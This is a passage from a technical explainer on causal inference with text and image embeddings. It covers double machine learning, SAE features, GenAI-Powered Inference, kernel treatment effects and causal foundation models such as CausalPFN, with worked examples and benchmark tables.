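That is still too slow for valid confidence intervals, which require the product of the outcome and treatment models' errors to shrink faster than n^(−1/2). Each error would typically have to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), and with 12 dimensions, the function would need more than six derivatives for that. Schulte and colleagues therefore add the assumption that the function is built up in steps, each with only a few inputs, and prove that neural networks can then learn it fast enough. However, the step that reduces the 12-dimensional surface to a few numbers must still be very smooth. The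 proof also assumes that training finds the best-fitting network, which isn't guaranteed.

### Film reviews and chest X-rays

Schulte and colleagues tested these ideas on real texts and images but simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew that the true effect was 2. The texts were IMDb film reviews, which BERT turned into 768-dimensional embeddings. The images were 3,769 chest X-rays of children, one per patient, with embeddings from a network pretrained on other X-rays.

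In the simpler experiment, the confounder was each item's label. Positive reviews and children with pneumonia had a 0.7 probability of treatment, and the others had a 0.3 probability. A positive review or pneumonia label also lowered the outcome. If half the reviews are positive, 70% of the treated reviews and 30% of the untreated ones are positive, so the raw comparison understates the effect by 0.4 times the amount that label lowers the outcome.

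For the reviews, double machine learning with plain linear models removed this bias and gave confidence intervals that usually contained the true effect. The estimates stayed too low when it used lasso or random forests instead, and when the researchers used only an outcome model, even a linear one. The X-rays showed the same pattern, though linear double machine learning had slightly more bias there. Each comparison used only five simulations, but when the researchers repeated the linear X-ray analysis 200 times, the estimates were spread around the true effect as the theory predicts.

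With 500 X-rays, the pretrained embeddings gave unbiased estimates, while networks trained from scratch on the same images left a strong negative bias. Training those networks on all 3,769 X-rays didn't remove the bias.

In a harder experiment, Schulte and colleagues used another network to compress each embedding to five numbers, which served as the confounders. Neural networks then did much better than random forests, and only double machine learning with a neural network gave reliable confidence intervals. The confounders were calculated from the embeddings, so the embeddings were certain to contain them. This experiment therefore tests estimation but not whether a pretrained model keeps real confounders. The experiment with labels does test that, but sentiment and pneumonia are among the easiest things to predict from these embeddings.

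### SAE features against other text controls

Adjusting for more information can make it harder to find comparable texts. In *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, Zhong, Keith and Field (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) features improve this trade-off. They trained an SAE with 128 features on OpenAI embeddings, with at most 32 active per text.

They used the features in double machine learning and in a matching method. The matching method classifies each feature as absent, weak or strong in a text, and compares treated and untreated texts only if they have the same level on every feature. They compared the results with those from matching on topics from a topic model and from double machine learning on the original embeddings, as Schulte and colleagues recommend.

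The texts were 18,331 posts from internet newsgroups and 62,007 EU laws. For the posts, the confounder was whether the post was about computers, whether it was about religion, or which of three topics it covered, depending on the setting. For the laws, it was which of five overlapping labels applied. The true effect was again 2. The table shows the root-mean-square error over 100 simulations for estimates that used all 128 SAE features.

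| Confounder | No adjustment | Topic-model matching | SAE matching | Double ML, embeddings | Double ML, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 0.153 | 0.116 | 0.049 | 0.187 | 0.048 |
| Religion | 0.087 | 0.048 | 0.025 | 0.120 | 0.029 |
| Three topics | 0.157 | 0.111 | 0.045 | 0.191 | 0.054 |
| Five labels (EU laws) | 0.287 | 0.035 | 0.064 | 0.291 | 0.133 |

SAE features did best on the newsgroup posts, but topic-model matching had about half their error on the EU laws, the most realistic of the four tests. Topic-model matching also found partners for 21% of the treated laws, compared with only 0.25%, or roughly 100 documents, for SAE matching. Matching so few laws did little harm here because the effect was the same for every text, but in a real study, an estimate from 100 unusual laws might not apply to the rest.

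The newsgroup results also depend on where Zhong and colleagues set the boundary between weak and strong. When they moved it, topic-model matching had a lower error than matching on all the SAE features in all four tests, though sometimes by very little. The SAE matching results changed less as the boundary moved. On the EU laws, 91% of the confidence intervals from SAE matching contained the true effect, compared with 7% for the topic model.

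Selecting a smaller set of SAE features that predict the treatment made matching easier. With religion as the confounder, the share of treated posts with a match rose from 0.4% to 82%. But the average bias rose from 0.006 to 0.039, probably because the selected features missed some of the confounding.

Double machine learning on the original embeddings was worse than no adjustment in every test, which contradicts the results on film reviews and X-rays. The SAE features were computed from the same embeddings and did better, so the problem must lie in how the outcome and treatment models used the embeddings, not in missing information. Zhong and colleagues suspect that simple models learn more easily from SAE features, and that more careful tuning would narrow the gap. Even with SAE features, none of the confidence intervals from double machine learning contained the true effect, so a small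 error bar from this method doesn't guarantee a good estimate.

SAE features have the advantage that people can read descriptions of them. The feature selected most often for religion makes sense, since its description refers to posts that cite chapters and verses of the Bible. If the selected features were unrelated to the suspected confounder, the researcher would have reason to distrust the estimate. Sensible features are only weak reassurance, because a confounder that the SAE missed won't appear among them.

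### Randomised experiments

If the editor tosses a coin to decide which articles get a picture, nothing confounds the comparison. The treatment probability, one of the two parts of the doubly robust formula, is then known to be 0.5, so even badly wrong outcome predictions don't bias the estimate in large samples.

Good predictions still make the estimate more precise. Suppose the variance of shares among articles with the same treatment is 14, of which 9 comes from topic. Adjusting for topic reduces the variance of the estimate by 9/14, or 64%. Without adjustment, the editor would need 2.8 times as many articles to get the same precision.

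De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models*, used predictions from language models for this purpose. They gave each model details about a participant in a survey experiment, such as age, income and politics, and asked how that person would respond with and without the treatment. They computed one estimate per model by putting its predictions into the doubly robust formula in place of g, and another using an outcome model trained only on the experiment. They then took a weighted average of these estimates, choosing the weights to minimise its variance.

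In large samples, this average is at least as precise as the best of the separate estimates. If a language model's predictions are useless, its estimate gets little weight. This is much safer than replacing the participants with a language model, because wrong predictions would then lead directly to a wrong answer.

They tested the method on small samples drawn from completed experiments. With few participants, it reduced the variance by 5–30%, depending on the study and the comparison method. At 75 participants, this meant that the same precision required up to 20% fewer participants. In larger samples, the variance was only 2–3% lower than with the ordinary doubly robust estimate, because the experiment then had enough data to train a good outcome model. The language models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and larger models predicted better than smaller ones, so newer models might help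 more. But published studies may appear in a model's training data, which could make its predictions better than they would be for a new experiment.

Researchers also use embeddings to find out who benefits most from a treatment. In *From Tokens to Policy*, Cadei, Otchere and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a trial in Uganda that gave cash grants to randomly chosen groups of young people. They computed embeddings of satellite images taken before the programme, trained an SAE on images of other parts of the country, and combined its features with survey data to get 170 characteristics that might affect how much the grants helped.

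When tested one at a time, 71 of the characteristics appeared related to the effect on skilled employment and 45 to the effect on business assets. Many of these are probably only correlated with something that changes the effect. Cadei and colleagues give the example of a programme that works better near markets. Roads would also appear to matter, because places with markets tend to have roads, but building a road to a place without a market wouldn't make the programme work better there. A larger trial makes this problem worse, because it detects more of these indirect associations.

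The method therefore adds a characteristic only if it still predicts the effect given those already selected, then removes any that have become redundant. It kept three characteristics for employment: two groups of districts defined by language, and how much the vegetation varied from place to place. It kept only vegetation greenness for business assets, where gains were larger in greener areas.

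Cadei and colleagues call these results hypotheses for field validation. The trial randomised the grants but not the vegetation, so it can show that grants worked better in greener areas but not that greenness was the reason. Their causal interpretation also assumes that each real influence has its own SAE feature or survey variable, which is a strong assumption given how much SAE features can change with the random seed. A second analysis, of cash transfers in Ghana, selected seasonal waterways and patches of forest, but that programme wasn't randomised, so even the basic comparison needs further assumptions.

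## Estimating the effects of texts, and effects on texts

In the previous section's studies, a text or image contained information about confounders. In other studies, the treatment is a feature of a text, and the outcome is how readers respond. For example, a campaign might ask whether mentioning a candidate's military service makes voters like the candidate more, and a town council might ask whether rude comments win less support than civil ones. Text can also be the outcome, as when a council asks whether a reminder about civility changes what people say.

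### Why controlling for the text can fail

In an experiment that Christian Fong and Justin Grimmer published in 2016, 1,886 voters rated biographies of political candidates from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The researchers assigned the biographies at random, so the voters who read about veterans were similar to the other voters. But veterans' biographies could still differ from the others in more than military service. Suppose 70% of veterans' biographies mention a university, compared with 40% of the others, and mentioning one adds 10 points to the rating. Veterans would then score 3 points higher on average even if voters didn't care about military service.

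The obvious remedy is to adjust for an embedding of each biography, but positivity fails if the embedding is good, as it did with the picture captions. A good embedding also reveals whether the biography mentions military service, so the treatment model gives almost every biography a probability close to 0 or 1.

Suppose a biography doesn't mention military service, but the treatment model gives it a 0.999 probability of doing so. The doubly robust formula gives this biography a weight of 1 / 0.001 = 1,000. In a study of 1,000 biographies, if the outcome model's prediction for this one is off by 5 points, the error moves the estimate by 5 points. Capping the weights would limit the error's effect, but the data would still lack comparable biographies with and without military service.

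A weaker embedding might omit the military service, but it might also omit the universities, which would leave the bias of 3 points. Researchers need a summary of the text that keeps the confounders and drops the treatment.

### GenAI-Powered Inference

Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, propose a method they call GenAI-Powered Inference, or GPI.

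1. Have an open language model write the texts, or repeat existing texts word for word. Set the temperature to zero, so that the model's activations fully determine the text.
2. Save the last layer's activations at the last token as a vector R. For Llama 3 8B, this has 4,096 numbers.
3. Show the texts to randomly chosen readers and record their ratings Y. Set T to 1 for texts with the feature of interest and 0 for the others.
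4. Train a network that turns R into a lower-dimensional vector f(R), called the deconfounder, and predicts the rating from it. The network has one branch for treated texts, μ₁, and another for untreated texts, μ₀. Training minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − μ_Tᵢ(f(Rᵢ)))²

5. Train a treatment model on f(R) instead of R.
6. Put both models' predictions for held-out texts into the doubly robust formula.

The important difference from Causal BERT is that step 4 does not train the network to predict the treatment. Suppose the expected rating is 50 + 5T + 10e, where e is 1 if the biography mentions a university. The branch for treated texts can predict 55 + 10e and the other branch 50 + 10e. Both predictions depend on e, but f(R) doesn't have to encode whether the candidate served, because the choice of branch already supplies that. If f(R) contains only e, biographies with and without military service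 share the same values of f(R), and positivity holds.

For this to work, the treatment and the confounding features must be separable, which roughly means that the treatment can be changed while the confounding features stay the same. Imai and Nakamura give the example "He is a lawyer", where an editor can change the pronoun without changing the profession. By contrast, changing "Mr." to "Mrs." in "Mr. Zhou said he would pay" means changing the pronoun too. If the title is the treatment and the pronoun has its own effect on readers, the two are not separable.

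Military service is a less clear case. Adding a sentence about it makes a biography longer, and length may affect ratings. An editor could cut another sentence to compensate, but that would change the biography in another way. Voters may also rate a general more highly than a private. The deconfounder would then need to record rank to predict ratings among veterans, and having a rank implies that the candidate served.

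The method also relies on R containing all the confounding features. Imai and Nakamura argue that R must contain these features because the model computes the text from R. That argument applies to the activations at every token, but in practice they keep only those at the last token. They describe this as an approximation that generally works well.

### How well GPI recovers known effects

To test GPI, Imai and Nakamura had Llama 3 8B write 4,000 biographies and simulated the ratings. In the first set of tests, the treatment was whether a biography contained the word "military", "veteran" or "army", and the confounders were a topic and the biography's sentiment. In the second set, the treatment and one confounder were topics that shared many of their typical words, so separability probably failed. The true effect was between 10 and 20 points.

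The table gives the average bias over 200 simulations. The BERT method, by Lin Gui and Victor Veitch, fine-tunes BERT as Causal BERT does, then estimates the treatment probability from the predicted outcomes.

| Separable | Confounding | No adjustment | BERT method | GPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Weak | 3.61 | 0.58 | −0.33 |
| Yes | Moderate | 7.95 | 2.09 | −1.07 |
| Yes | Strong | 86.0 | 208 | −14.6 |
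| No | Weak | 2.20 | 6.18 | 3.23 |
| No | Moderate | 4.39 | 12.1 | 6.70 |
| No | Strong | 44.0 | 207 | 76.3 |

When the features were separable and confounding was weak or moderate, GPI removed most of the bias, and about 95% of its confidence intervals contained the true effect. When confounding was strong, GPI was still far better than the alternatives, but its bias was about as large as the effect.

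When separability failed, GPI was worse than no adjustment at every level of confounding, and none of its confidence intervals contained the true effect. The estimated treatment probabilities for many untreated texts were close to zero, which would have given researchers some warning, so they should plot these probabilities before trusting an estimate. All 200 simulations in each row used the same biographies and varied only the random noise in the ratings, so the results don't show how much GPI's performance varies across collections of texts.

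An overly large deconfounder can also make estimates worse. *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) reports a simulation with a true effect of 1. It used vectors of 4,096 numbers, of which 16 fully determined the treatment and the rest determined the confounders. With a network of suitable size, the average absolute error was 1.7, still larger than the effect, and 96.5% of the confidence intervals contained the true effect. With an unnecessarily large network, the error rose to 3.3 and the share fell to 76%, because the deconfounder had room to keep information about the treatment. Imai and Nakamura recommend choosing the network that best predicts outcomes for new texts, since information that predicts only the treatment shouldn't help with that.

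### Candidates, protests and rhetoric

Imai and Nakamura then applied GPI to the ratings from Fong and Grimmer's voters. Only 362 of the 5,291 ratings were of biographies with one of the three military keywords. GPI estimated that military background raised ratings by 4.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 8.6. The BERT method estimated an implausible 45.7 points, and its treatment probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99 for every observation.

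GPI's estimate is more plausible, but nobody knows the true effect. The keywords are also a crude measure of military background, because a biography that says only that a candidate "served in the Navy" counts as untreated.

A second application had a better benchmark. Fong and Grimmer had also tested whether describing American commitments to Hong Kong made people more likely to say the US government should support protesters there. They built the texts by combining randomly chosen passages, so an ordinary regression on the text's features should estimate the effect roughly correctly.

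| Survey | Regression | GPI | BERT method |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 24.4 |
| October 2020 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

GPI's estimates were close to the regression's in both surveys, while the BERT method's were far off in the first and slightly closer than GPI's in the second. Randomising the passages had already removed most of the confounding. The comparison therefore shows that, unlike the BERT method in 2019, GPI didn't distort the results of a sound experiment, but it is weaker evidence of how well GPI removes confounding.

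The second paper also reanalysed an experiment on political rhetoric, in which 3,317 people compared pairs of arguments on the same issue. Each argument used one of 14 rhetorical elements. Appeals to authority were the most persuasive, and personal attacks made arguments less persuasive. The estimates were similar whether the activations came from Llama 3 8B, the much larger Llama 3.3 70B or the small Gemma 3 1B.

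It is less clear that the activations need to come from a model that generated or repeated the text. In a study of censorship that adjusted for the content of Chinese social media posts, ready-made Qwen3 embeddings gave broadly similar results to GPI, but Sentence-BERT embeddings, from an older model, reversed the sign of one estimate. This suggests that any sufficiently rich representation may work, even if it isn't guaranteed to determine the text.

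Readers may also fail to notice a feature, or think they see one that isn't there. Imai and Nakamura estimate the effect of noticing a feature by using its presence as an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only by changing the treatment. Suppose that, after adjustment, mentioning military service raises ratings by 4 points and raises the share of readers who notice it by 0.8. Among readers who notice it only when it is there, noticing it raises ratings by 4 / 0.8 = 5 points. This assumes that nobody responds to the mention without noticing it, which Imai and Nakamura acknowledge may be false.

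### Creating treatments with SAE features

GPI needs a researcher to specify the treatment in advance. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) also use a model's internal features to suggest treatments. One of their datasets contains public comments at California council meetings, labelled as civil or uncivil. Civility is a broad concept, so they look for narrower features that might affect it.

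1. Run the comments through a language model with an SAE, and find features whose strengths differ between civil and uncivil comments. A sparse probe ranks these features, and a person picks ones with sensible descriptions, such as insults.
2. Ask the model to reply to a comment as a council member. While it writes, steer it by adding α‖a‖d to each activation vector a at a chosen layer, where d is the feature's direction and α is the strength. Repeat this for 25 values of α from 0 to 1.2.
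3. Score how well the feature responds to steering and how coherent the replies are.
4. Treat the fifth of replies with the highest measured intensity as treated and the fifth with the lowest as untreated.
5. Compute embeddings of these replies with a separate model, remove the treatment from them, and use what remains as controls.

Intensity is the average cosine similarity between the feature's direction and the model's activations over the reply. To compare features, Feldman and colleagues average the intensity at each steering strength and fit a straight line to the averages. The intensity score is

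I* = |slope| × range / mean absolute error of the line

Suppose average intensity rises by 0.10 as α goes from 0 to 1, and the averages lie a mean of 0.005 from the line. The score is then 0.10 × 0.10 / 0.005 = 2. If intensity stayed flat at first and then jumped, the line would fit badly and the score would be lower. Another language model rates coherence from 0 to 3, and multiplying the two scores gives the IC score. With a coherence of 2.5, the feature in the first example would have an IC score of 5. Features in the middle layers had the highest average IC scores in all three models tested, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

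A published example shows why steering alone isn't enough to isolate the effect of rudeness. Qwen replied to a resident who had asked the council to ban leaf blowers. Without steering, the reply strongly supported the ban. With slight steering towards insults, it was still polite but raised concerns about the effect on businesses, and with stronger steering it mocked the resident. Because the reply's position on the ban changed along with its rudeness, a reader who disliked the last reply might have been reacting to either.

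### Removing the treatment from the embedding

Feldman and colleagues compare two ways of removing the treatment. Dimension-by-dimension removal predicts each number in the embedding from the treatment and subtracts the prediction:

x̃ⱼ = xⱼ − x̂ⱼ(T)

When the treatment has two values, the prediction is roughly the average for each group. If the first number averages 3 in treated replies and 1 in untreated ones, subtracting the prediction changes a treated reply's 3.4 to 0.4 and an untreated reply's 0.7 to −0.3. The other method drops the first principal component, the direction in which the embeddings vary most, because steering with an effective feature tends to concentrate information about the treatment there.

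Both methods make the treatment harder to predict, but they can also remove information about confounders. Suppose 80% of insulting replies oppose the ban and 20% of other replies do. Suppose also that opposing the ban lowers readers' agreement by 10 points, and that insults have no effect. The raw difference in agreement between insulting and other replies is then 0.6 × −10 = −6 points. If one number in the embedding is 1 for opposition and 0 for support, a linear regression that adjusts for it gives the correct effect of zero.

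Dimension-by-dimension removal subtracts 0.8 from this number for insulting replies and 0.2 for the others. The number now averages zero in both groups, so the regression can no longer adjust for the fact that insulting replies oppose the ban more often. The estimate is −6, the same as with no adjustment.

Feldman and colleagues prove that the bias is at most 2Lδ, where δ is how much the rest of the text still differs between the groups after adjustment, and L is how strongly such differences affect the outcome. If the groups still differ by 0.6 in opposition after adjustment, and opposition changes the outcome by 10 points, the bound is 12 points. Nobody can calculate δ for real texts, because nobody observes the rest of the text separately from the treatment.

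### When removal fails

Feldman and colleagues tested removal only on simulated outcomes, which they built from the embeddings after removal. On average, the parts of the text that affected the outcome were therefore about the same in treated and untreated replies. A simple difference in means might have estimated the effect well, at least when the simulated relationships were linear, but they don't report one. The tests show whether removal repairs positivity, but not whether it leaves the kind of confounding in the leaf-blower example.

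The true average effect was always 5. The table gives the average size of the bias.

| IC score | Model | Full embedding | Dimension by dimension | First component dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Gemma 2 9B | 4.25 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Above 0.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.89 | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| Above 0.5 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.08 | 1.58 | 1.13 |
| Below 0.5 | Gemma 2 9B | 2.33 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Below 0.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.76 | 0.47 | 1.07 |
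| Below 0.5 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.78 | 379.38 | 0.80 |

For features with IC scores above 0.5, both methods removed most of the bias. The large bias with full embeddings probably comes from the final step of the estimation, which looks for an effect h(X) that minimises the average of

[(Y − μ(X)) − h(X)(T − π(X))]²

Here μ(X) is the predicted outcome and π(X) is the treatment probability. If the embedding X predicts the treatment almost perfectly, T − π(X) is close to zero for every text, and almost any h fits equally well. The fitting procedure also penalises large coefficients. This would pull the estimated effect towards zero, which would explain a bias of about 4 when the true effect is 5.

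Among features with low IC scores, dimension-by-dimension removal worked well for Gemma and Llama but failed badly for Qwen. Feldman and colleagues don't explain why. In their breakdowns, the huge errors came from early-layer features steered on the council comments, and only with two of the three embedding models. The standard deviation was 1,279, more than three times the average bias, so a few extreme results probably account for most of that bias. The typical error in the effects for individual texts was about 174,000, so positive and negative errors must have largely cancelled out in the average.

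This pattern suggests that the final step is unstable. That step fits a coefficient for every number in the embedding, and the two embedding models with the huge errors produce 768 numbers per text, while the third produces 384. A weak feature may also leave few usable replies, because the analysis keeps a comment only if it has produced both high- and low-intensity replies. But the number of coefficients can't fully explain the errors, because dropping the first component removed only one coefficient and gave an average bias of 0.80.

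Feldman and colleagues excluded features with low IC scores from their main results, which is reasonable because researchers can calculate the score before collecting any outcomes. Comparing the two removal methods would be another useful check, because a large disagreement would reveal a failure like Qwen's.

Even a good estimate of one feature's effect doesn't show that it was the best feature to change. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) studies which feature of a text or image should be changed, instead of fixing the treatment in advance.

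### Texts as the outcome

Suppose a council tosses a coin before each meeting to decide whether the chair reads out a reminder about civility. The outcome is the text of the comments. Nobody can subtract one comment from another, so the usual average treatment effect isn't defined. Researchers could score each comment for politeness and compare the averages, but they would miss any change the score doesn't measure.

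They would also miss some changes in politeness itself, because opposite effects on different speakers can cancel out in an average. *Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* (Muandet, Kanagawa and colleagues, 2018) therefore compares the whole distributions of outcomes with and without the treatment.

The comparison uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two outcomes are. For embeddings y and y′, the Gaussian kernel is

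k(y, y′) = exp(−‖y − y′‖² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on σ. The kernel treatment effect, τ, is a distance between the two distributions:

τ² = E[k(Y(1), Y′(1))] + E[k(Y(0), Y′(0))] − 2E[k(Y(1), Y(0))]

Y′(t) is the outcome for a second, independently chosen unit, and Y(1) and Y(0) in the last term also come from independent units. The first two terms measure how similar texts are within each condition, and the last measures how similar they are across conditions.

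Suppose each embedding is a single number for tone, from −1 (hostile) to 1 (friendly), and σ = 1. Without the reminder, two comments both score 0. With it, one scores −1 and the other 1, so the average tone is 0 either way. We estimate each term by averaging over all pairs, including each comment paired with itself.

- With the reminder, the average similarity is (1 + 1 + 0.135 + 0.135) / 4 = 0.568.
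- Without it, the average similarity is 1.
- Across the two conditions, every pair has a similarity of 0.607.

The squared distance is 0.568 + 1 − 2 × 0.607 ≈ 0.355, so the distance is about 0.60. With this kernel, the distance reflects a change that does not appear in the averages. A linear kernel, yy′, would have given zero because it compares only the averages.

If the council uses the reminder mostly at heated meetings rather than at random, researchers have to adjust for the type of meeting, as they would with an ordinary outcome. *Kernel Treatment Effects with Adaptively Collected Data* (2025) replaces the outcome Y in the doubly robust formula with φ(Y), the function that gives Y's similarity to every possible outcome. The formula then estimates the difference between the average function with the reminder and the average function without it. The size of that difference is the kernel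 treatment effect.

### What the distance leaves out

The estimated distance will usually be above zero even if the reminder does nothing, because two random samples of comments usually differ by chance. To test whether the reminder had an effect in the coin-toss experiment, researchers could shuffle the "reminder" and "no reminder" labels among the meetings many times and check how often the shuffled data give a distance at least as large as the real one.

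*Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026) evaluates three doubly robust tests on confounded data, including texts represented by Qwen3 embeddings. With 1,500 observations of oncology notes, the tests detected a real difference about 83% of the time. When there was no difference, they wrongly reported one about 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

The same work warns that different texts can have the same embedding. If the reminder only replaced some comments with others that had identical embeddings, the distance would be zero even though the texts had changed. The Gaussian kernel can't recover information lost in the embedding, although it can in principle distinguish any two distributions of embeddings.

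A distance above zero shows that the texts changed, but not how. If we swap the two groups in the example, so that comments score −1 and 1 without the reminder and 0 with it, the distance is still 0.60, although the reminder now makes the comments less polarised instead of more. A change in topic could also produce the same distance as a change in tone.

The distance has no natural unit either. With σ = 10 instead of 1, the same four comments have a distance of about 0.009. Researchers can't tell from this number alone whether an effect is large or small, or compare it with a distance from a study that used another embedding.

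To find out how the texts changed, researchers have to look at where the two distributions differ. *Semiparametric Efficient Test for Interpretable Distributional Treatment Effects* (2026) describes a test that learns the locations in the outcome space where they do. The council could read the comments nearest to those locations and might notice that neutral comments had become rarer. It should then check the pattern on comments it hadn't used to find it, because a search through thousands of possible differences will almost always turn up some by chance.

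## Networks pretrained to estimate treatment effects

The methods in the last two sections fit new outcome or treatment models for every dataset. Developers instead train a causal foundation model once, on a huge number of simulated datasets whose true effects they know. An analyst then gives it a new table of units, with their characteristics, treatments and outcomes, and it returns an effect estimate without any change to its weights.

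The design comes from prior-data fitted networks, which are transformers (the architecture behind language models) that take a whole table as input, much as a chat model takes a prompt with examples in it. The best known, TabPFN, only makes predictions. Given the news site's articles, it could predict how many shares an article that happened to have a picture would get. Developers train a causal foundation model to estimate how many shares an article would get if the editor added a picture.

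### The training loop

Stith and colleagues, whose introduction to these networks appeared in September 2026, describe a loop with four steps.

1. Draw a causal model at random from a large family, called the prior. The model specifies which variables influence which, and by what equations. In one draw, an article's topic might influence both pictures and shares.
2. Generate an observational dataset from that model, say 200 articles. Each article has only the outcome for the treatment it got.
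3. Intervene on the model. Replace the equation that decides which articles get pictures with a fixed value, leave the other equations alone, and compute the outcome again.
4. Give the network the dataset from step 2 and the characteristics of a new article, and have it predict the result of step 3. Adjust the weights to make the right answer more probable, then start again with a new causal model.

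For a network called CausalPFN, the quantity to minimise in step 4 is

L = −log q(μₜ(x) | x, t, D)

Here μₜ(x) is the true mean outcome under treatment t among units with characteristics x, D is the dataset, and q is the probability density the network assigns to that mean. If the true mean is 9 shares, the loss is 1.6 when the network assigns 9 a density of 0.2, and 0.9 when the density is 0.4.

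Step 3 requires simulated data because no real table contains each unit's outcome under both treatments. A predictive network can train on real tables because it needs only the outcomes that occurred.

The first three openly available networks differ in what they predict and which causal models they trained on.

| Network | Prediction | Causal models in the prior | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | The outcome under a treatment | A broad mix, including some with hidden confounders | 7.3 million |
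| CausalPFN | The mean outcome under a treatment | Only models that satisfy ignorability and positivity | 20 million |
| CausalFM | The difference between the two outcomes | A separate network for each of three sets of assumptions | 2.7 million |

CausalFM's first network assumes ignorability. The second allows hidden confounders but needs an instrument. The third needs a mediator that carries the treatment's whole effect and that the hidden confounders don't influence directly.

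### Two causal models that fit the same table

The training loss is lowest when the network outputs the Bayesian answer under the prior. Computing that answer exactly would require weighting every causal model by how often the simulator draws it and how well it fits the data, then combining the effects the models imply. The network approximates this in a single run. Its estimates of real effects are reliable only if the prior contains something close to the real process and the effect is identifiable among the models in the prior.

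Suppose the news site's records show the following, and nothing else about the articles.

| | Hits | Flops |
|---|---|---|
| With a picture | 40 | 10 |
| Without | 10 | 40 |

In model A, the editor tosses a coin to decide whether to illustrate each article, and a picture raises the chance of a hit from 20% to 80%. In model B, pictures have no effect. Half the articles are big and always become hits, the other half are small and never do, and the editor illustrates 80% of the big articles and 20% of the small ones. In both models, half the articles are illustrated, and 80% of the illustrated articles and 20% of the others become hits. But the effect of a picture on the chance of a hit is 60 percentage points in A and zero in B.

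Suppose the simulator draws A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. Both fit the table equally well, so the data don't change those weights. The ideal answer is a 70% chance that the effect is 60 points and a 30% chance that it is zero. The mean of 42 points is wrong under both models. Longer pretraining brings the network closer to this ideal answer, but a million more articles would not change the answer itself. If the prior had included only A, the network would have learned to report 60 points with confidence, or zero if the prior had included only B.

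The CausalPFN paper proves a general version of this. As the dataset grows, the mean of the ideal answer converges to the true value if and only if that value is identifiable within the prior. In *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025) introduce CausalFM and object to Do-PFN's broad prior because the effect may not be identifiable within it, in which case Do-PFN's answer may never converge to the true effect. They want the analyst to use subject knowledge to decide which assumptions hold, then pick the network trained under them.

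That is sound advice for an analyst who has such knowledge. If nobody can rule out model B, an answer that stays split between 60 points and zero is better than a confident 60. But the 70:30 split comes from the simulator's settings and doesn't depend on how this editor chooses pictures. Do-PFN's output can also hide the split, because it predicts the outcome rather than the effect. Its ideal answer here would be a 71% chance that an article with a picture becomes a hit (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50%), and a reader couldn't tell from that number that it averages two incompatible models.

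### The comparison on job-training data

In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde used a randomised trial of job training to check whether methods for non-experimental data would have correctly estimated its effect on earnings. Stith and colleagues tested the three networks on a benchmark derived from his data. The benchmark combines the trial's trainees with people from one of two American surveys, the CPS (16,177 people in all) or the PSID (2,675). A generative model fitted to these data simulates each person's earnings with and without training, so the true effects are known.

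Each method received two scores. The CATE error is the root-mean-square error of the estimated effects for people with particular characteristics, and the ATE error is the error in the average effect as a share of the true average. A method that estimated effects of 3 and 3 when the true effects were 2 and 4 would have a CATE error of 1 and an ATE error of zero. A method that always estimated zero effect would have an ATE error of 1.

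The table gives means over ten simulated versions of each dataset. The T-learner fits separate outcome models to treated and untreated people, while the S-learner fits one model with treatment as an input. Inverse propensity weighting uses only treatment probabilities. The DR-learner uses the doubly robust formula.

| Method | CATE error, CPS (thousands of dollars) | CATE error, PSID | ATE error, CPS | ATE error, PSID | Seconds |
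|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 8.97 | 14.00 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 18 |
| Do-PFN | 11.96 | 20.20 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 115 |
| CausalFM | 12.34 | 22.27 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 31 |
| T-learner | 9.04 | 13.65 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 1,803 |
| Double machine learning | 9.96 | 15.45 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 1,808 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | – | – | 0.15 | 0.08 | – |
| S-learner | 12.45 | 20.61 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 901 |
| DR-learner | 13.45 | 24.09 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 1,821 |

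CausalPFN about matched the T-learner on individual effects, even though it had never trained on these data. On the average effect, it did worse than inverse propensity weighting on both datasets, and its error on the PSID data was six times the T-learner's. Do-PFN and CausalFM did barely better than always predicting no effect. Their errors hardly varied between simulated versions of the data, which Stith and colleagues take as a sign that these networks systematically shrink effects towards zero.

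The difference in speed depends partly on how much time the experiment allowed for tuning the classical methods. An automatic search had 900 seconds to tune each outcome or treatment model, and the classical methods' times are almost exactly multiples of that. The S-learner, which needs one model, took 901 seconds, and the T-learner, which needs two, took 1,803. A shorter search would have narrowed the gap but might have made the classical methods less accurate.

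One of the three people who wrote the introduction also helped develop CausalPFN. But Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation*, got much the same results on the same benchmark. In their tests on two datasets, the ATE errors were 0.13 and 0.22 for CausalPFN, 0.87 and 0.92 for Do-PFN, and 1.00 on both for CausalFM.

The simulated earnings depend only on treatment and recorded characteristics, so ignorability holds by construction. This suits CausalPFN, whose prior makes the same assumption, but the results don't show how well any of the networks would perform with a hidden confounder. A prior with identifiable effects also isn't enough for good results, because the version of CausalFM in this test assumed ignorability too and did worst of the three.

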